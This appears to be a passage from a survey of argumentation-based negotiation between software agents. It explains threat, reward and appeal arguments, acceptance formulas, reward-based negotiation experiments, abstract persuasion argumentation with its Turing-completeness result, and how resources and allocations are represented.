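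One early system built on such arguments was PERSUADER, which mediates simulated labour talks between a union and a company. In *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation*, Sycara (1990) argued that persuasion is central to negotiation because it changes what the negotiators believe and do. As Sycara (1990) explains in *Negotiation Planning*, PERSUADER combines settlements from similar past disputes with numerical utilities for several issues. In one of its plans, it tells a company that granting seniority rights makes a plant more efficient, to change the weight the company puts on seniority.

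### Arguing from a model of the listener

PERSUADER stands between the two parties. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, designed agents that persuade each other directly. Each has four kinds of mental state:

- *Beliefs* are about the world and about other agents' mental states. They can be wrong, and they can contradict each other.
- *Desires* can also conflict. A robot on Mars may want both to dig and to save its battery.
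- *Goals* are a consistent subset of the desires. In the implemented version, the agent picks the subset with the highest total value.
- *Intentions* are what the agent plans in order to reach its goals. It can carry out some of them itself (*intentions-to*) and needs another agent for the rest (*intentions-that*).

Persuasion starts from an intention-that. Suppose a digging robot working in dim light wants a second robot with a better camera to scan the area. The second robot refuses because scanning would take time away from its own digging. The first robot can choose from six types of argument, each with its own precondition.

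| Argument | What the sender must believe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | It can harm a goal that the listener values more than the one behind the refusal | "Scan the area, or I'll smash your lens." |
| Promise of reward | It can serve a goal that the listener values more than the one behind the refusal | "Scan the area, and I'll sort your samples from the debris." |
| Appeal to a past promise | The listener once promised this act in exchange for help | "You said you'd sort my samples if I scanned for you." |
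| Counterexample | The listener has itself acted against the goal it now cites | "You went through worse heat during the blasting." |
| Appeal to prevailing practice | Another agent did the same thing without harming the same goal | "I worked in that heat and took no damage." |
| Appeal to self-interest | The act serves a desire of the listener, which hasn't noticed this | "If we both dig here at once, neither of us gets anything, so let's take turns." |

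The rule for counterexamples does not quite match the examples. Under the formal rule, the listener's past act conflicted with the goal, so the argument accuses the listener of inconsistency. But in one example, a teenager refuses to study until midnight for the sake of her health, and her parent points out that she stayed at a party until 2 a.m. with no ill effects. This corrects her belief that late nights harm her. The difference affects how she can reply. Kraus and colleagues note that an agent accused of inconsistency can answer that it wouldn't have done the past act either if it had realised the consequences.

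Which arguments make sense also depends on the type of listener. An agent with no memory can't hold a broken promise against anyone, so it has little reason to believe ordinary threats and promises. An agent that already draws every conclusion from its beliefs gains nothing from an appeal to self-interest.

An agent with several arguments available sends them one at a time, starting with the mildest. The order is prevailing practice, counterexample, past promise, self-interest, promise of reward and finally threat. Kraus and colleagues reason that a threat has the greatest immediate effect but may be burdensome to carry out, and that threats lose their force if the sender never carries them out. Rewards come before threats because rewards encourage cooperation.

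Unlike the two agents with one nail, which trusted each other's reports, the receiver here evaluates each request, because the sender may be lying. It first checks whether it can do what the sender asks. Then it checks whether the act conflicts with its current goals and, for an appeal, whether the facts are as stated. It refuses if there is a conflict and no convincing argument, and accepts if there is a convincing argument and no conflict. In the remaining cases, and for all threats and promises, it calculates an acceptance value:

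A = [(n₀ + 1)/(n₁ + 1) + 2(h₀ + 1)/(h₁ + 1)] × (v₁ + 1)/(v₀ + 1).

The subscript 0 stands for refusing and 1 for accepting. Here n is the number of steps in the agent's plan, h is the number of those steps that need another agent's help, and v is the total value of the goals the agent would achieve. A request that changes none of these values gets a score of 3. The agent accepts if A is above a threshold that its designer sets.

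For a threat, the agent replaces v₀ with

v₀ − r(v₀ − vₚ),

where vₚ is the value it would be left with if the sender carried out the threat, and r is the share of the sender's past threats that it did carry out. The agent adjusts n₀ and h₀ in the same way. For a promise, it counts the step that the reward would save it, multiplied by the sender's record of keeping promises. Kraus and colleagues arrived at these formulas by trial and error.

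### The same message as a promise and a threat

In this system, agents send threats and promises with the same *Request* message. If *j* wants *i* to do *a*, a promise has the form

Request(Do(i, a), Do(i, a) → Do(j, b)),

meaning "Please do *a*; if you do, I will do *b*." A threat has the form

Request(Do(i, a), ¬Do(i, a) → Do(j, b)),

meaning "Please do *a*; if you don't, I will do *b*." Neither form records whether the listener wants *b*. "If you dig here, I will dig beside you tomorrow" is a promise to a robot that needs help and a threat to one that wants the minerals for itself.

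The sender relies on its own beliefs about what the listener wants, and a mistake can turn a threat into a reward. Suppose the digger tells the camera robot, "Scan the area. If you don't, I'll leave the site." If the camera robot would be glad to have the site to itself, the threat gives it a reason to refuse.

Separate message types make the sender's meaning explicit. In *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation*, Sierra, Jennings and colleagues (1997) let agents back their proposals with arguments. In the reading notes *61, A framework for argumentation-based negotiation* (2009), a blogger lists the framework's persuasive acts as *threaten*, *reward* and *appeal*, and objects that it is "not fully worked out". But a label conveys only what the sender intends, so threatening that a digger will leave won't sway a robot that wants it to leave.

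Amgoud and Prade, in *Formal Handling of Threats and Rewards in a Negotiation Dialogue*, distinguish the sender's view of a threat or reward from the receiver's. They write a threat as a triple ⟨H, h, φ⟩, where h is what the sender wants, φ is a goal of the receiver, and H is a minimal set of the sender's beliefs from which it follows that φ fails if h does not happen. In a reward, φ follows from H together with h. The sender builds the triple from the goals it believes the receiver has, but the receiver assesses it using its own goals. If φ is not one of them, it has zero importance.

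The strength of a threat depends on α, the certainty of the least certain belief in H, and β, the importance of φ. The simplest measure is the smaller of the two. On a scale from 0 to 5, a threat with (α, β) = (3, 2) scores 2 and beats one with (1, 5), which scores 1. This seems wrong for unlikely disasters, so Amgoud and Prade also propose

min(max(λ, α), β),

where a larger λ gives certainty less influence. With the simple measure, a certain but minor threat (5, 2) ties with an unlikely but serious one (2, 5). With λ = 3, they score 2 and 3, so the serious threat is stronger.

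Their definitions still overlap. If both agents share a goal h, the triple ⟨∅, h, h⟩ counts as both a threat and a reward, because h helps both agents if it happens and hurts both if it doesn't. In *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*, Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade used research in psychology to remove the overlap. They classify a statement of the form "if you do this, that will happen" by asking two questions.

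| | The consequence is good for the listener | The consequence is bad for the listener |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker would bring it about | Reward | Threat |
| Someone or something else would | Tip | Warning |

López-Rousseau and Ketelaar found that this test correctly predicted 92% of people's classifications. The formal definitions also require that what a threat tries to prevent is bad for the speaker and what a reward encourages is good for them. When a helpline worker says "If you open this file, your computer will crash", it is a warning because the virus, not the helpline, causes the crash.

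Some cases are still disputable. Kraus and colleagues give the example of management telling a union that a wage increase would force layoffs, which they treat as a threat. If management has a choice, the union needs to know whether it would really go through with the layoffs. But if the company can't afford the workers, the message is closer to a warning, and the union should look at the accounts.

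### Correcting a belief or changing a payoff

An argument can lead an agent to accept an offer by correcting a belief about what the offer is worth, or by changing the consequences of accepting or refusing. Amgoud and Prade's main example contains both. A boss asks a worker to do overtime, and the worker objects, thinking that the work isn't late. The boss explains that a colleague is ill, so the work is late and the firm will pay a penalty if nobody does overtime. This corrects the worker's belief, since the work was already late before the boss spoke.

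The worker then asks for the overtime to be paid, and the boss refuses because of the cost. The worker threatens to strike. A strike would bring both the penalty and extra costs, so the boss agrees to pay. The boss learns something new about the worker's plans from the threat, but the worker also controls whether the strike happens, whereas the colleague would still be ill whatever the boss did next.

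In Amgoud and Prade's system, an argument about the facts defeats a threat or reward if it contradicts one of the beliefs the threat or reward is based on, regardless of which argument is stronger. The boss could therefore defeat the threat by showing that the worker would not strike. The rule "no paid overtime, so strike" is among the worker's least certain beliefs, but a threat message does not include certainty levels, so the boss doesn't find this out.

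In a simulation by Kraus and colleagues, one agent persuades another with a promise. The two agents share a table with four blocks. Agent 1 can move only blocks B and C, and Agent 2 can move only A and D. In the first round they disagree only about B, which Agent 1 wants in position 2 and Agent 2 wants in position 6. Agent 2 asks Agent 1 to move B, and Agent 1 refuses. Agent 2 then promises to put A in position 6 in the second round, where Agent 1 will want it, and Agent 1 moves B.

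Keeping B in position 2 is worth 5 to Agent 1. In the second round, having A in position 6 is worth 25, and so is keeping D in position 1. Kraus and colleagues point out that Agent 2 could instead have threatened to move D away. The table adds up these three values for Agent 1, assuming it believes what Agent 2 says.

| What Agent 2 says | Agent 1 refuses | Agent 1 moves B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5 + 25 = 30 | 25 |
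| "I'll put A in position 6." | 5 + 25 = 30 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| "Otherwise I'll move D." | 5 | 25 |

With no argument, Agent 1 does better by refusing. The promise raises the value of agreeing, and the threat lowers the value of refusing. Agent 1 moves B in both cases, but it ends up with 50 after the promise and 25 after the threat, compared with 30 if Agent 2 had made no argument. An agent can therefore accept an offer and still end up worse off than if it had not negotiated.

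Suppose Agent 1 thinks Agent 2 will keep its promise with probability p. Moving B is then worth 25 + 25p on average, which is more than 30 only if p is above 0.2. (In one place the paper gives the value of B's position as 15 instead of 5, in which case p must be above 0.6.) If p is lower, Agent 1 refuses, even though both agents would gain if Agent 2 kept its promise.

Agent 1 has some reason to distrust Agent 2's promise. Getting B moved is worth 5 to Agent 2, and keeping the promise reduces that gain by 4, because Agent 2 must give up a second-round desire worth 20 for one worth 16. It gains 1 if it keeps its word and 5 if it doesn't. In the simulation, Agent 2 began the second round by putting A where it wanted, and it refused when Agent 1 asked for position 6. It agreed only after Agent 1 reminded it of the promise. When an agent evaluates such a reminder, it adds its own reliability,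 a number its designer chose, to the acceptance value.

### When a threat or promise is credible

Another problem is that carrying out a threat gains the sender nothing directly. If the camera robot refuses to scan and the digger smashes its lens, the digger has spent effort and the area is still unscanned. Kraus and colleagues' rule for a credible threat compares how much the sender wants the requested act with how much carrying out the threat would hurt the sender. But by the time the sender has to decide, the listener has already refused. Kraus and colleagues recognise this when they discuss agents without memory. With such a listener, the sender has no reputation to protect and so no reason to follow through. The exception is what they call a *bounded* threat, where the sender has already arranged for the punishment to follow a refusal and has usually told the listener so.

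A sender must keep a promise that works, but it has nothing more to do after a threat that works. This makes threats tempting to a sender that expects to succeed. If the threat fails, the sender must either use resources to carry out the punishment or lose credibility.

Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade give three conditions for a strong threat, based on experiments with people:

1. The speaker can actually do what it threatens. An author who threatens to have a journal editor committed to a psychiatric ward won't get far.
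2. Doing it would not hurt the speaker. "Behave, or we're leaving" is more convincing from a mother who wants to go home than from one in an important meeting.
3. The punishment is not out of proportion to the offence.

In one experiment on the third condition, a parent wanted to stop a child from telling a brother that Santa does not exist. Threatening to ground the child was much more effective than threatening to return all the presents to the shop.

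Rewards need to meet only the first two conditions. People found a promise of $100 for good behaviour just as credible as a promise of a cartoon that evening. Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade suggest this is because a promise commits the speaker in a way that a threat does not. They leave open whether a reward can be so large that people stop believing the promise.

### Experiments on negotiating with rewards

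Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues (2007), in *Negotiating using rewards*, built a system that uses only promises. An earlier model, in *Persuasive negotiation for autonomous agents*, also covered threats and appeals. Ramchurn and colleagues left out threats because they tend to damage relationships and may not be carried out. They left out appeals because these usually require both agents to reason in the same way.

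Their protocol has two persuasive messages. With *reward(α, β, p, q)*, agent α promises to do q if agent β accepts the deal p and the agents carry it out. With *askreward(α, β, p, q)*, α asks β to promise q in return for the deal. If β accepts, the promise becomes a commitment that an outside institution can check. For example, if a buyer wants a red car, the seller might promise her at least 10% off her yearly servicing if she takes a blue one at the asking price, or she might ask for that discount herself.

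In the experiments, pairs of agents negotiated twice over four issues, and the second negotiation took place only if the first succeeded. Each agent cared more than the other about two of the issues. A reward was a promise to limit demands in the second negotiation. An agent that gained more than it conceded in the first negotiation offered a reward, and an agent that conceded more than it gained asked for one. Agents lost utility as time passed. Ramchurn and colleagues assumed that agents always kept their promises.

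Ramchurn and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first used standard concession tactics with no rewards. The second used the same tactics but added rewards to its offers. The third used a purpose-built tactic to choose offers and rewards together, looking for combinations the other side would like. Each group had 80 agents, and a fourth group mixed 40 of the second kind with 40 of the third. Each agent met another agent 50 times, and the researchers averaged the results over 15 repetitions.

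| Group | Offers per agreement | Success rate | Joint utility per agreement | Joint utility per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tactics | 547 | 0.87 | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Standard tactics plus rewards | 58 | 0.99 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Mixed group | 56 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Purpose-built reward tactic | 26 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 2.02 |

Ramchurn and colleagues report that the purpose-built tactic improved the utility of deals by 26% and needed 21 times fewer messages. The 26% comes from the last column, which counts a failed negotiation as zero, so it includes the benefit of failing less often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the improvement was about 10%.

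The purpose-built tactic also searches for better offers, which would help even without rewards, so comparing the first two groups is a better test of the rewards themselves. Adding rewards cut the number of offers by about 90% and nearly eliminated failures, but it raised the utility of a completed deal by only about 3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from reaching agreement faster and more often. A reward also saves time in the second negotiation by narrowing the range of outcomes left to discuss.

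The benefits also depended on the agents' targets and the delay before the second negotiation. When Ramchurn and colleagues raised one agent's target well above its partner's, that agent gained at its partner's expense and the negotiation took more offers. When they extended the delay beyond three seconds, a long time for these agents, future rewards lost so much value that more pairs settled without them, and agreement took more offers.

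## Persuasion as a formal relation between arguments

A worker who learns that a colleague is ill and a worker who is promised extra pay may both abandon their earlier position and agree to work overtime. Dung's theory can't represent this change because it only determines which arguments are acceptable in a given graph. Adding or abandoning an argument produces a new graph, and the evaluation starts again.

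In *Abstract Argumentation / Persuasion / Dynamics*, Arisaka and Satoh (2018) present abstract persuasion argumentation, which keeps Dung's arguments and attacks and adds a *persuasion relation*. Through this relation, one argument can introduce a new argument or replace an existing one with another. The relation does not record why the persuasion works, so it does not distinguish good teaching from manipulation, or persuading with a threat from persuading with a fact.

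### Inducing and converting

The designer first lists every argument that could come up. At any moment some of these are *visible*, which means they are in play, and the others are *invisible*. A *state* consists of the visible arguments and the attacks among them, so each state is an ordinary Dung graph. Persuasion changes the state in one of two ways:

- An argument x *induces* z if x makes z visible and removes nothing. The notation is (x, ε, z), where ε marks the empty place.
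- An argument x *converts* y into z if x makes z visible in place of y. The notation is (x, y, z).

For example, a seller's remark that this is the last console in the shop might induce "I should decide today" in a buyer. It might also convert "I'll wait for the sales" into "I'll take it now".

Conversion can also delete an argument without adding a new one. If x converts y into x itself, y disappears and x, which was already visible, stays. By contrast, *Disagree and Commit* (2025), a paper on how far agents' judgments stay aligned as a debate grows, only allows additions. Its dummy "annihilator arguments" can imitate removal, but the old argument stays in the graph.

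A persuasion is *possible* in a state if x is visible, no visible member of the *reference set* attacks x, and, for a conversion, y is also visible. The reference set can be any set of arguments and represents what the listener is aware of and can use in defence.

Let V be the set of visible arguments, and let Γ be any non-empty selection of the possible persuasions. The next set of visible arguments is

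V′ = (V \ neg(Γ)) ∪ pos(Γ),

where neg(Γ) contains every argument that some persuasion in Γ converts, and pos(Γ) contains every argument that some persuasion in Γ induces or puts in another's place. In words: start with the visible arguments, take away the converted ones, then add the new ones. Because the additions come last, an argument that one persuasion removes and another produces stays visible. (Read literally, Arisaka and Satoh's definition of pos(Γ) would never let a new argument appear. The version here is the corrected one that Arisaka and Ito (2020), in *Numerical Abstract Persuasion Argumentation for Expressing Concurrent Multi-Agent Negotiations*, use.)

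The rule does not determine Γ. If three persuasions are possible, any of the 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty selections may occur.

### The piano and the shoulder bag

Three people are discussing what to buy. Mrs Y suggests a Hello Kitty shoulder bag for Elma. Mr Z thinks they should get a piano. Mr X attacks Mr Z's argument by pointing out that Elma doesn't like music. Mr Z's argument can convert Mrs Y's suggestion into a plan to go to Yamaha for a piano. This plan is invisible at first.

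Whether the conversion is possible depends on the reference set.

| Reference set | Can Mr Z persuade Mrs Y? | Visible arguments after a successful persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Y's two arguments | Yes | Mr X's objection, Mr Z's case for a piano, the Yamaha plan |
| Mrs Y's two arguments and Mr X's objection | No | (no change) |

Mr X's objection appears in both rows, and the graph includes the attack on Mr Z's argument in both. But Mrs Y can resist only if she is aware of the objection. If she was out of the room when Mr X raised it, she goes to Yamaha.

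Arisaka and Satoh extend the definition of an acceptable set to account for persuasion. In Dung's theory, Mrs Y's suggestion is acceptable by itself because nothing attacks it. In the extended theory, a set must also prevent any persuasion that would remove one of its members at the next step. The suggestion alone fails this test, but the suggestion together with Mr X's objection passes.

The objection must reach Mrs Y before she changes her mind, however. If she hears it afterwards, it blocks any further persuasion by Mr Z's argument but doesn't bring back the shoulder bag. The grounded set of the new state contains Mr X's objection and the Yamaha plan, so the plan stands even though the argument that produced it is now defeated. To avoid this, the designer would have to add an attack from the objection to the plan, or a conversion back to the bag.

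The rule also lets a refuted objection block a persuasion. Suppose Elma's teacher reports that Elma plays the piano happily every day, which attacks Mr X's objection, and nobody rebuts the report. In Dung's theory, the report defends the case for a piano. But under the persuasion rule, any visible member of the reference set that attacks Mr Z's argument blocks it, even if that member has been refuted. Mrs Y can therefore remain unpersuaded by citing Mr X's objection. That may be realistic for a stubborn listener. A designer who wants reasonable listeners could require the reference set to be acceptable, which would exclude the objection.

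### When order matters

In Arisaka and Satoh's other story, nobody can block the persuasions, but two of them compete. Alice is at London Bridge at 7 pm, waiting to have dinner with Bob. Tom phones to say that her brother Chris is at Camden Bar and needs her urgently. Katie tells Alice that she has left her laptop at King's library and has a presentation the next morning. Tom's argument can convert "I'm having dinner with Bob" into "I'm going to Camden Bar", while Katie's can convert it into "I'm going to King's library".

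If Tom succeeds first, the dinner plan becomes invisible. Katie's persuasion is then impossible, because it must start from that plan. Nothing in the example makes the plan visible again, so Alice will never go to the library, however good Katie's reasons are. Likewise, if Katie succeeds first, Alice will never go to the bar.

The rule also permits a third outcome that the story doesn't mention, in which both conversions happen in the same step and Alice plans to go to both places at once. An attack between the two plans would mark them as incompatible but wouldn't stop them from appearing together.

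Alice needs excuses, whichever way she goes. If she goes to the bar, she has to explain why she isn't fetching the laptop, and if she goes to the library, she has to explain why she isn't seeing Chris. In every case she also has to excuse herself to Bob, so an observer can predict that excuse without knowing who will persuade her first. (The paper's text gives the number of the library excuse as the predictable one, apparently by mistake, since Alice wouldn't need it at the library.)

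To state such predictions exactly, Arisaka and Satoh use branching-time logic, a tool from the analysis of computer programs. It treats the possible futures as a tree that splits wherever more than one thing can happen next. Two of its operators are enough for Alice:

- EF p means that p holds at some point on at least one branch.
- AF p means that p holds at some point on every branch.

EF(Alice plans to go to the bar) and EF(Alice plans to go to the library) are both true, but AF is false for both plans. AF(Alice makes her excuse to Bob) is true provided that no persuasion that stays possible is postponed forever. Without this condition, there is a branch on which Alice repeats her excuse about the library forever and never makes the one to Bob, because an argument can induce something that is already visible.

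The operators can also take a reference set. EF(Mrs Y plans to go to Yamaha) is false if the set includes Mr X's objection and true otherwise.

### Two people who persuade each other

Arisaka and Satoh give an abstract example in which the states can cycle forever. It has four arguments, two of them visible at the start, and can be read as a disagreement between two business partners, Ann and Ben.

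- A₁: Ann wants to cut the price.
- B₁: Ben wants to advertise.
- A₂: Ann agrees with Ben that they should advertise.
- B₂: Ben agrees with Ann that they should cut the price.

A₁ and B₁ are visible at first. A₁ can convert B₁ into B₂, and B₁ can convert A₁ into A₂. A₂ also induces B₁, because hearing Ann argue for advertising reminds Ben of his original view, and B₂ induces A₁ in the same way. There are no attacks, so the reference set makes no difference. The table lists every state the partners can reach.

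| Visible arguments | Different states they can reach in one step |
|---|---|
| A₁, B₁ (start) | A₁, B₂; or A₂, B₁; or A₂, B₂ |
| A₁, B₂ | None |
| A₂, B₁ | None |
| A₂, B₂ | A₂, B₁, B₂; or A₁, A₂, B₂; or all four |
| A₂, B₁, B₂ | All four |
| A₁, A₂, B₂ | All four |
| All four | A₂, B₁, B₂; or A₁, A₂, B₂; or A₂, B₂ |

If only Ann persuades Ben in the first step, both of them want to cut the price and the matter is settled. If only Ben persuades Ann, they settle on advertising. But if they persuade each other at the same moment, they swap sides, and from then on every state leads to another one. A₂ and B₂ stay visible forever, while A₁ and B₁ can keep disappearing and coming back. (The paper's list of transitions omits the step from all four arguments back to A₂ and B₂, which the rule allows.)

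Most dialogue systems allow only one persuasion at a time because their agents take turns, and this rule would prevent the swap. Arisaka and Satoh leave it out because they wanted to model social forums, where several lines of persuasion run at once. They also point out how little the designer has to write down. Four arguments, two conversions and two inducements generate seven states here, much as a few rules generate an astronomical number of chess games.

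Abstract persuasion argumentation represents the dialogues that could take place, whereas *An action language-based formalisation of an abstract argumentation framework* (Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2024) explains one that has taken place, taking the dialogue and the order in which people spoke as input. Each new argument counts as accepted when someone utters it, and the statuses of all the arguments then update until they stop changing. An accepted argument has to become undecided before it can become rejected, which keeps two arguments that attack each other from switching back and forth forever. Munro and colleagues prove that the updating always ends and gives each dialogue a single outcome.

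### Turing-completeness and the number of arguments

Arisaka (2019) proved in *Turing-Completeness of Dynamics in Abstract Persuasion Argumentation* that persuasions can simulate any computer program. The proof uses a two-counter Minsky machine, a simple computer that can compute anything other computers can. The machine has a finite number of states and two counters that hold whole numbers. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter, and the other subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero and otherwise sends the machine to a different state.

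Arisaka represents each internal state by an argument, each possible value of each counter by another, and each instruction by a pair. Suppose the machine is in state q with a counter at 4, and its instruction is to add 1 and go to state r. Two steps of persuasion do this:

1. The instruction's main argument converts "the machine is in q" into "addition under way".
2. "Addition under way" converts "the counter is at 4" into "the counter is at 5". In the same step, "the counter is at 4" converts "addition under way" into "the machine is in r".

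The construction contains no attacks and no inducements, so conversion alone is enough.

Arisaka and Satoh prove that a framework with finitely many arguments has finitely many states, since n arguments have only 2ⁿ subsets. Such a system can run forever, as Ann and Ben's does, but it can't keep a count that grows without limit. The 2019 result doesn't contradict this, because its proof uses infinitely many arguments, one for every value a counter could reach, while the original definition allows only finitely many. With finitely many arguments, a program can in principle work out every reachable state and check any prediction about them, although 30 arguments already allow more than a billion states.

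Even with infinitely many arguments, the imitation is looser than "Turing-complete" suggests. Arisaka proves that every run of the machine has a matching run of persuasions, but does not prove the converse. In step 2, for example, the rule also allows just one of the two conversions. The simulated machine could then move to r with the counter still at 4, or raise the counter to 5 before the addition ends and add 1 again.

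These stray runs can make the argument for "halted" appear even when the machine never halts. For example, one machine starts with an empty counter, repeatedly adds 1 and then subtracts 1, and halts only if the counter is empty when it tries to subtract. This machine never halts, but a run of persuasions that skips the addition reaches the subtraction with an empty counter, so the argument for "halted" appears. The proof therefore does not show that it is impossible in general to predict whether an argument will ever become visible, which would normally follow from Turing-completeness.

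### What a negotiation still needs

The names in these stories are only labels, since the formalism does not record that the shoulder bag is Mrs Y's idea. It also uses a single reference set for all the persuasions in a step. Suppose Mr Z tries to persuade Mrs Y and her sister at once, and only the sister has heard Mr X's objection. Both women resist if the reference set contains the objection, and otherwise neither can. Arisaka and Satoh list using several reference sets as future work.

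With separate agents, a model could also represent lying. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, model agents that may send each other deceptive arguments. Each agent has some preferences that help it detect deception and others that determine whom it believes more, and an agent caught deceiving loses credibility. In *A concurrent language for modelling agents arguing on a shared argumentation space*, each agent runs its own program in parallel with the others, and adds, removes and checks arguments in one common graph. Any agent can remove any argument from that graph, whereas Mrs Y can keep hers if she knows the right objection.

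The formalism also has no quantities. An argument is either visible or not, so representing a buyer's cash requires one argument for each possible amount, as with Arisaka's counters. A buyer with anywhere from $0 to $650, in whole dollars, needs 651 arguments.

A sale also requires an exchange. The designer could write the payment and the delivery as separate conversions, but the rule may then carry out only the payment, leaving the seller with both the money and the console. A counter machine can skip an addition for the same reason. Arisaka and Ito note that Turing-completeness does not solve this problem. Their numerical version of the formalism adds a handshake, which ensures that payment and delivery happen together or not at all.

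## How money, goods and plans are represented

A handshake can tie payment to delivery only if the model records what each agent has available to pay or deliver. A *holding* is the quantity of one resource that one agent has at a given moment, such as a buyer's $650, and an *allocation* is the list of all the agents' holdings. Many negotiation systems record neither directly. The table shows four ways to describe a purchase in which a buyer with $650 pays $300 for one of a shop's two consoles.

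| Representation | The purchase |
|---|---|
| Issues with values | Item = console, Price = $300, Penalty = ? |
| Plans with resources | The buyer plans to play a game, which takes {console, television}, and has no console |
| Whole allocations | One offer: "The shop has 1 console and $300, and the buyer has 1 console and $350" |
| Quantities | Four numbers: consoles at the shop 1, consoles with the buyer 1, dollars at the shop 300, dollars with the buyer 350 |

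### Issues and values

An offer describes the terms of a deal as issues and values. In the 1998 language of Sierra and colleagues, an agent can also state a preference between values. Rahwan and colleagues give the example Pref(Price = £10, Price = £20), which means the agent would rather pay £10 than £20.

This format suits contracts because it can include terms such as high quality, a delivery date and a cancellation penalty. Nobody has a stock of these, so a list of holdings would leave them out. But "Price = $300" doesn't show whether the buyer has $300 or whether the shop still has a console. A buyer with $650 could make well-formed offers of $400 to each of two shops, but could not honour both.

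### Plans and what they need

Agents often bargain for a resource because they need it to carry out a plan. Sadri, Toni and Torroni (2002), in *An Abductive Logic Programming Architecture for Negotiating Agents*, designed agents as logic programs, which consist largely of if-then rules. Rahwan and colleagues reproduce one of their formulas:

plan(⟨hit(nail), hang(picture)⟩, {picture, nail, hammer}).

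The first part of a plan lists the actions in order, and the second lists the resources they require. The agent subtracts the resources it owns from those it needs, then negotiates for the rest. With this subtraction, the agent with the mirror would have found that it also lacked a hammer.

An agent in this design gives away any resource it doesn't need when asked. It refuses to give up a resource it does need unless the other agent suggests another acceptable plan for the same goal and promises to supply whatever that plan still lacks. The agents don't argue about beliefs. Rahwan and colleagues point out that giving resources away on request helps agents cooperate but may not suit an open market, where a self-interested agent would want something in return.

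Plans also provide a simple measure of progress. *16, Dialogues for Negotiation* (2007), reading notes on an earlier paper by Sadri, Toni and Torroni, defines the cost of a plan as the number of resources it still lacks. If no dialogue raises an agent's cost, a successful series of requests takes at most m × s dialogues, where m is the number of other agents and s is the number of missing resources. For example, an agent that lacks two resources and can ask three others needs at most six dialogues.

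Sadri, Toni and Torroni, in *Minimally intrusive negotiating agents for resource sharing*, extended the design to resources that agents take turns using. Each activity now comes with a resource, a duration, an earliest start and a latest finish. Suppose agent X needs a drill for three hours in a row between hour 1 and hour 5. It has the drill from 1 to 3 and again from 5 onwards, and agent Y has it from 3 to 5. X therefore needs one more hour, from 3 to 4. Whether Y can spare it depends on Y's own work:

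- If Y needs the drill for one hour between 4 and 10, it can give up the hour from 3 to 4 at no cost.
- If Y has scheduled an hour's work from 3 to 4 but could do it at any time before 10, it can move the work back an hour.
- If Y needs two hours in a row between 3 and 10, it can't simply give up the hour. It can exchange it for the hour from 5 to 6, which leaves Y with the drill from 4 to 6.

A bare request is enough in the first two cases but not in the third. Sadri and colleagues therefore arrange negotiation in stages. In the first stage, the agent that receives a request can only accept or refuse. In the second, it can also propose an exchange. Each stage solves more problems than the one before but requires the agents to disclose more. For example, when Y asks for the hour from 5 to 6, X learns something about Y's schedule.

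Sadri and colleagues also assume that an agent doesn't respond to requests for a resource while it is already negotiating over that resource. This rule prevents a third agent from taking the drill during the talks, but it makes that agent wait.

A set of resource names has no place for amounts. A plan that costs $300 would have to list three hundred separate dollars.

### Counting whole allocations

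When agents negotiate over resources, Amgoud and Vesic assume the set of offers contains every possible allocation. This lets an agent judge each allocation as a whole. For example, it can rank "both walkie-talkies for me" far above "one each" without putting a value on one walkie-talkie on its own.

The number of offers grows quickly, however. There are

(k + n − 1)! / (k! (n − 1)!)

ways to divide k identical units among n agents. Two consoles can go to two agents in 3 ways, and $650 in whole dollars can go to them in 651 ways, so a shop and a buyer with these resources have 3 × 651 = 1,953 possible allocations. Now add a reseller with $600. Two consoles can go to three agents in 6 ways, and the $1,250 they have between them can go to them in 783,126 ways. The total is 6 × 783,126 = 4,698,756.

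A program can easily store a few million offers, but the arguments about them are harder to handle. In Amgoud and Vesic's model, practical arguments for different offers attack each other. With just one argument per offer, the shop and the buyer would have 1,953 × 1,952 = 3,812,256 attacks to consider, and the three agents would have about 22 trillion.

A list of allocations also goes out of date all at once. Suppose the shop and the buyer have listed their 1,953 offers when the reseller buys one of the consoles for $300. The shop and the buyer now have one console and $950 between them. Every offer on their list divides two consoles and $650, so none of them is possible any more. The correct list now has 2 × 951 = 1,902 offers. The agents also have to build new arguments, since each old one supported an offer that is no longer possible.

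The longer list for three agents would still be valid after the purchase, which only moves the agents from one of the list's 4,698,756 entries to another. But the shop and the buyer can't change the reseller's holdings by themselves, so they can reach only 1,953 entries before the purchase and a different set of 1,902 afterwards. They must either keep millions of offers that they can't currently use or make a new list after every interruption.

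### A quantity for each holding

Arisaka and Ito avoid the list by attaching a number to a simple statement. Each agent has its own copy of "There is a dollar" and "There is a Switch" (the console in their example), and the number gives the quantity that the agent holds. Three agents and two kinds of resource need six numbers:

| | Shop | Buyer | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consoles before the reseller's purchase | 2 | 0 | 0 |
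| Dollars before | 0 | 650 | 600 |
| Consoles after | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dollars after | 300 | 650 | 300 |

The purchase changes four of the six numbers and leaves the statements unchanged. An agent can work out the complete allocation from the numbers when needed. The formalism hides a statement while its quantity is zero, so "There is a dollar" is hidden for the shop until the first sale.

One number can stand for many units only if the units are interchangeable. A scratched console and a new one would need separate statements. The quantities show that the buyer could pay $400 for a console but not whether the buyer is willing to, so the agents still need goals, preferences or arguments to choose a deal.

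### What side payments guarantee

In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when agents keep making deals that benefit them. Their model has finitely many agents and goods, and the goods can't be divided or shared. An allocation gives every good to exactly one agent. A deal is any change from one allocation to another, no matter how many agents and goods it involves. Agent i gets utility uᵢ(A) from the goods it has in allocation A.

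Money enters as side payments. Agent i pays an amount p(i), which is negative if the agent receives money, and all the payments add up to zero. A deal that changes allocation A into A′ is *individually rational* if there are payments that satisfy

uᵢ(A′) − uᵢ(A) > p(i)

for every agent the deal involves. In words, each of them gains more than it pays, or receives more than it loses. An agent whose goods stay the same may simply pay nothing.

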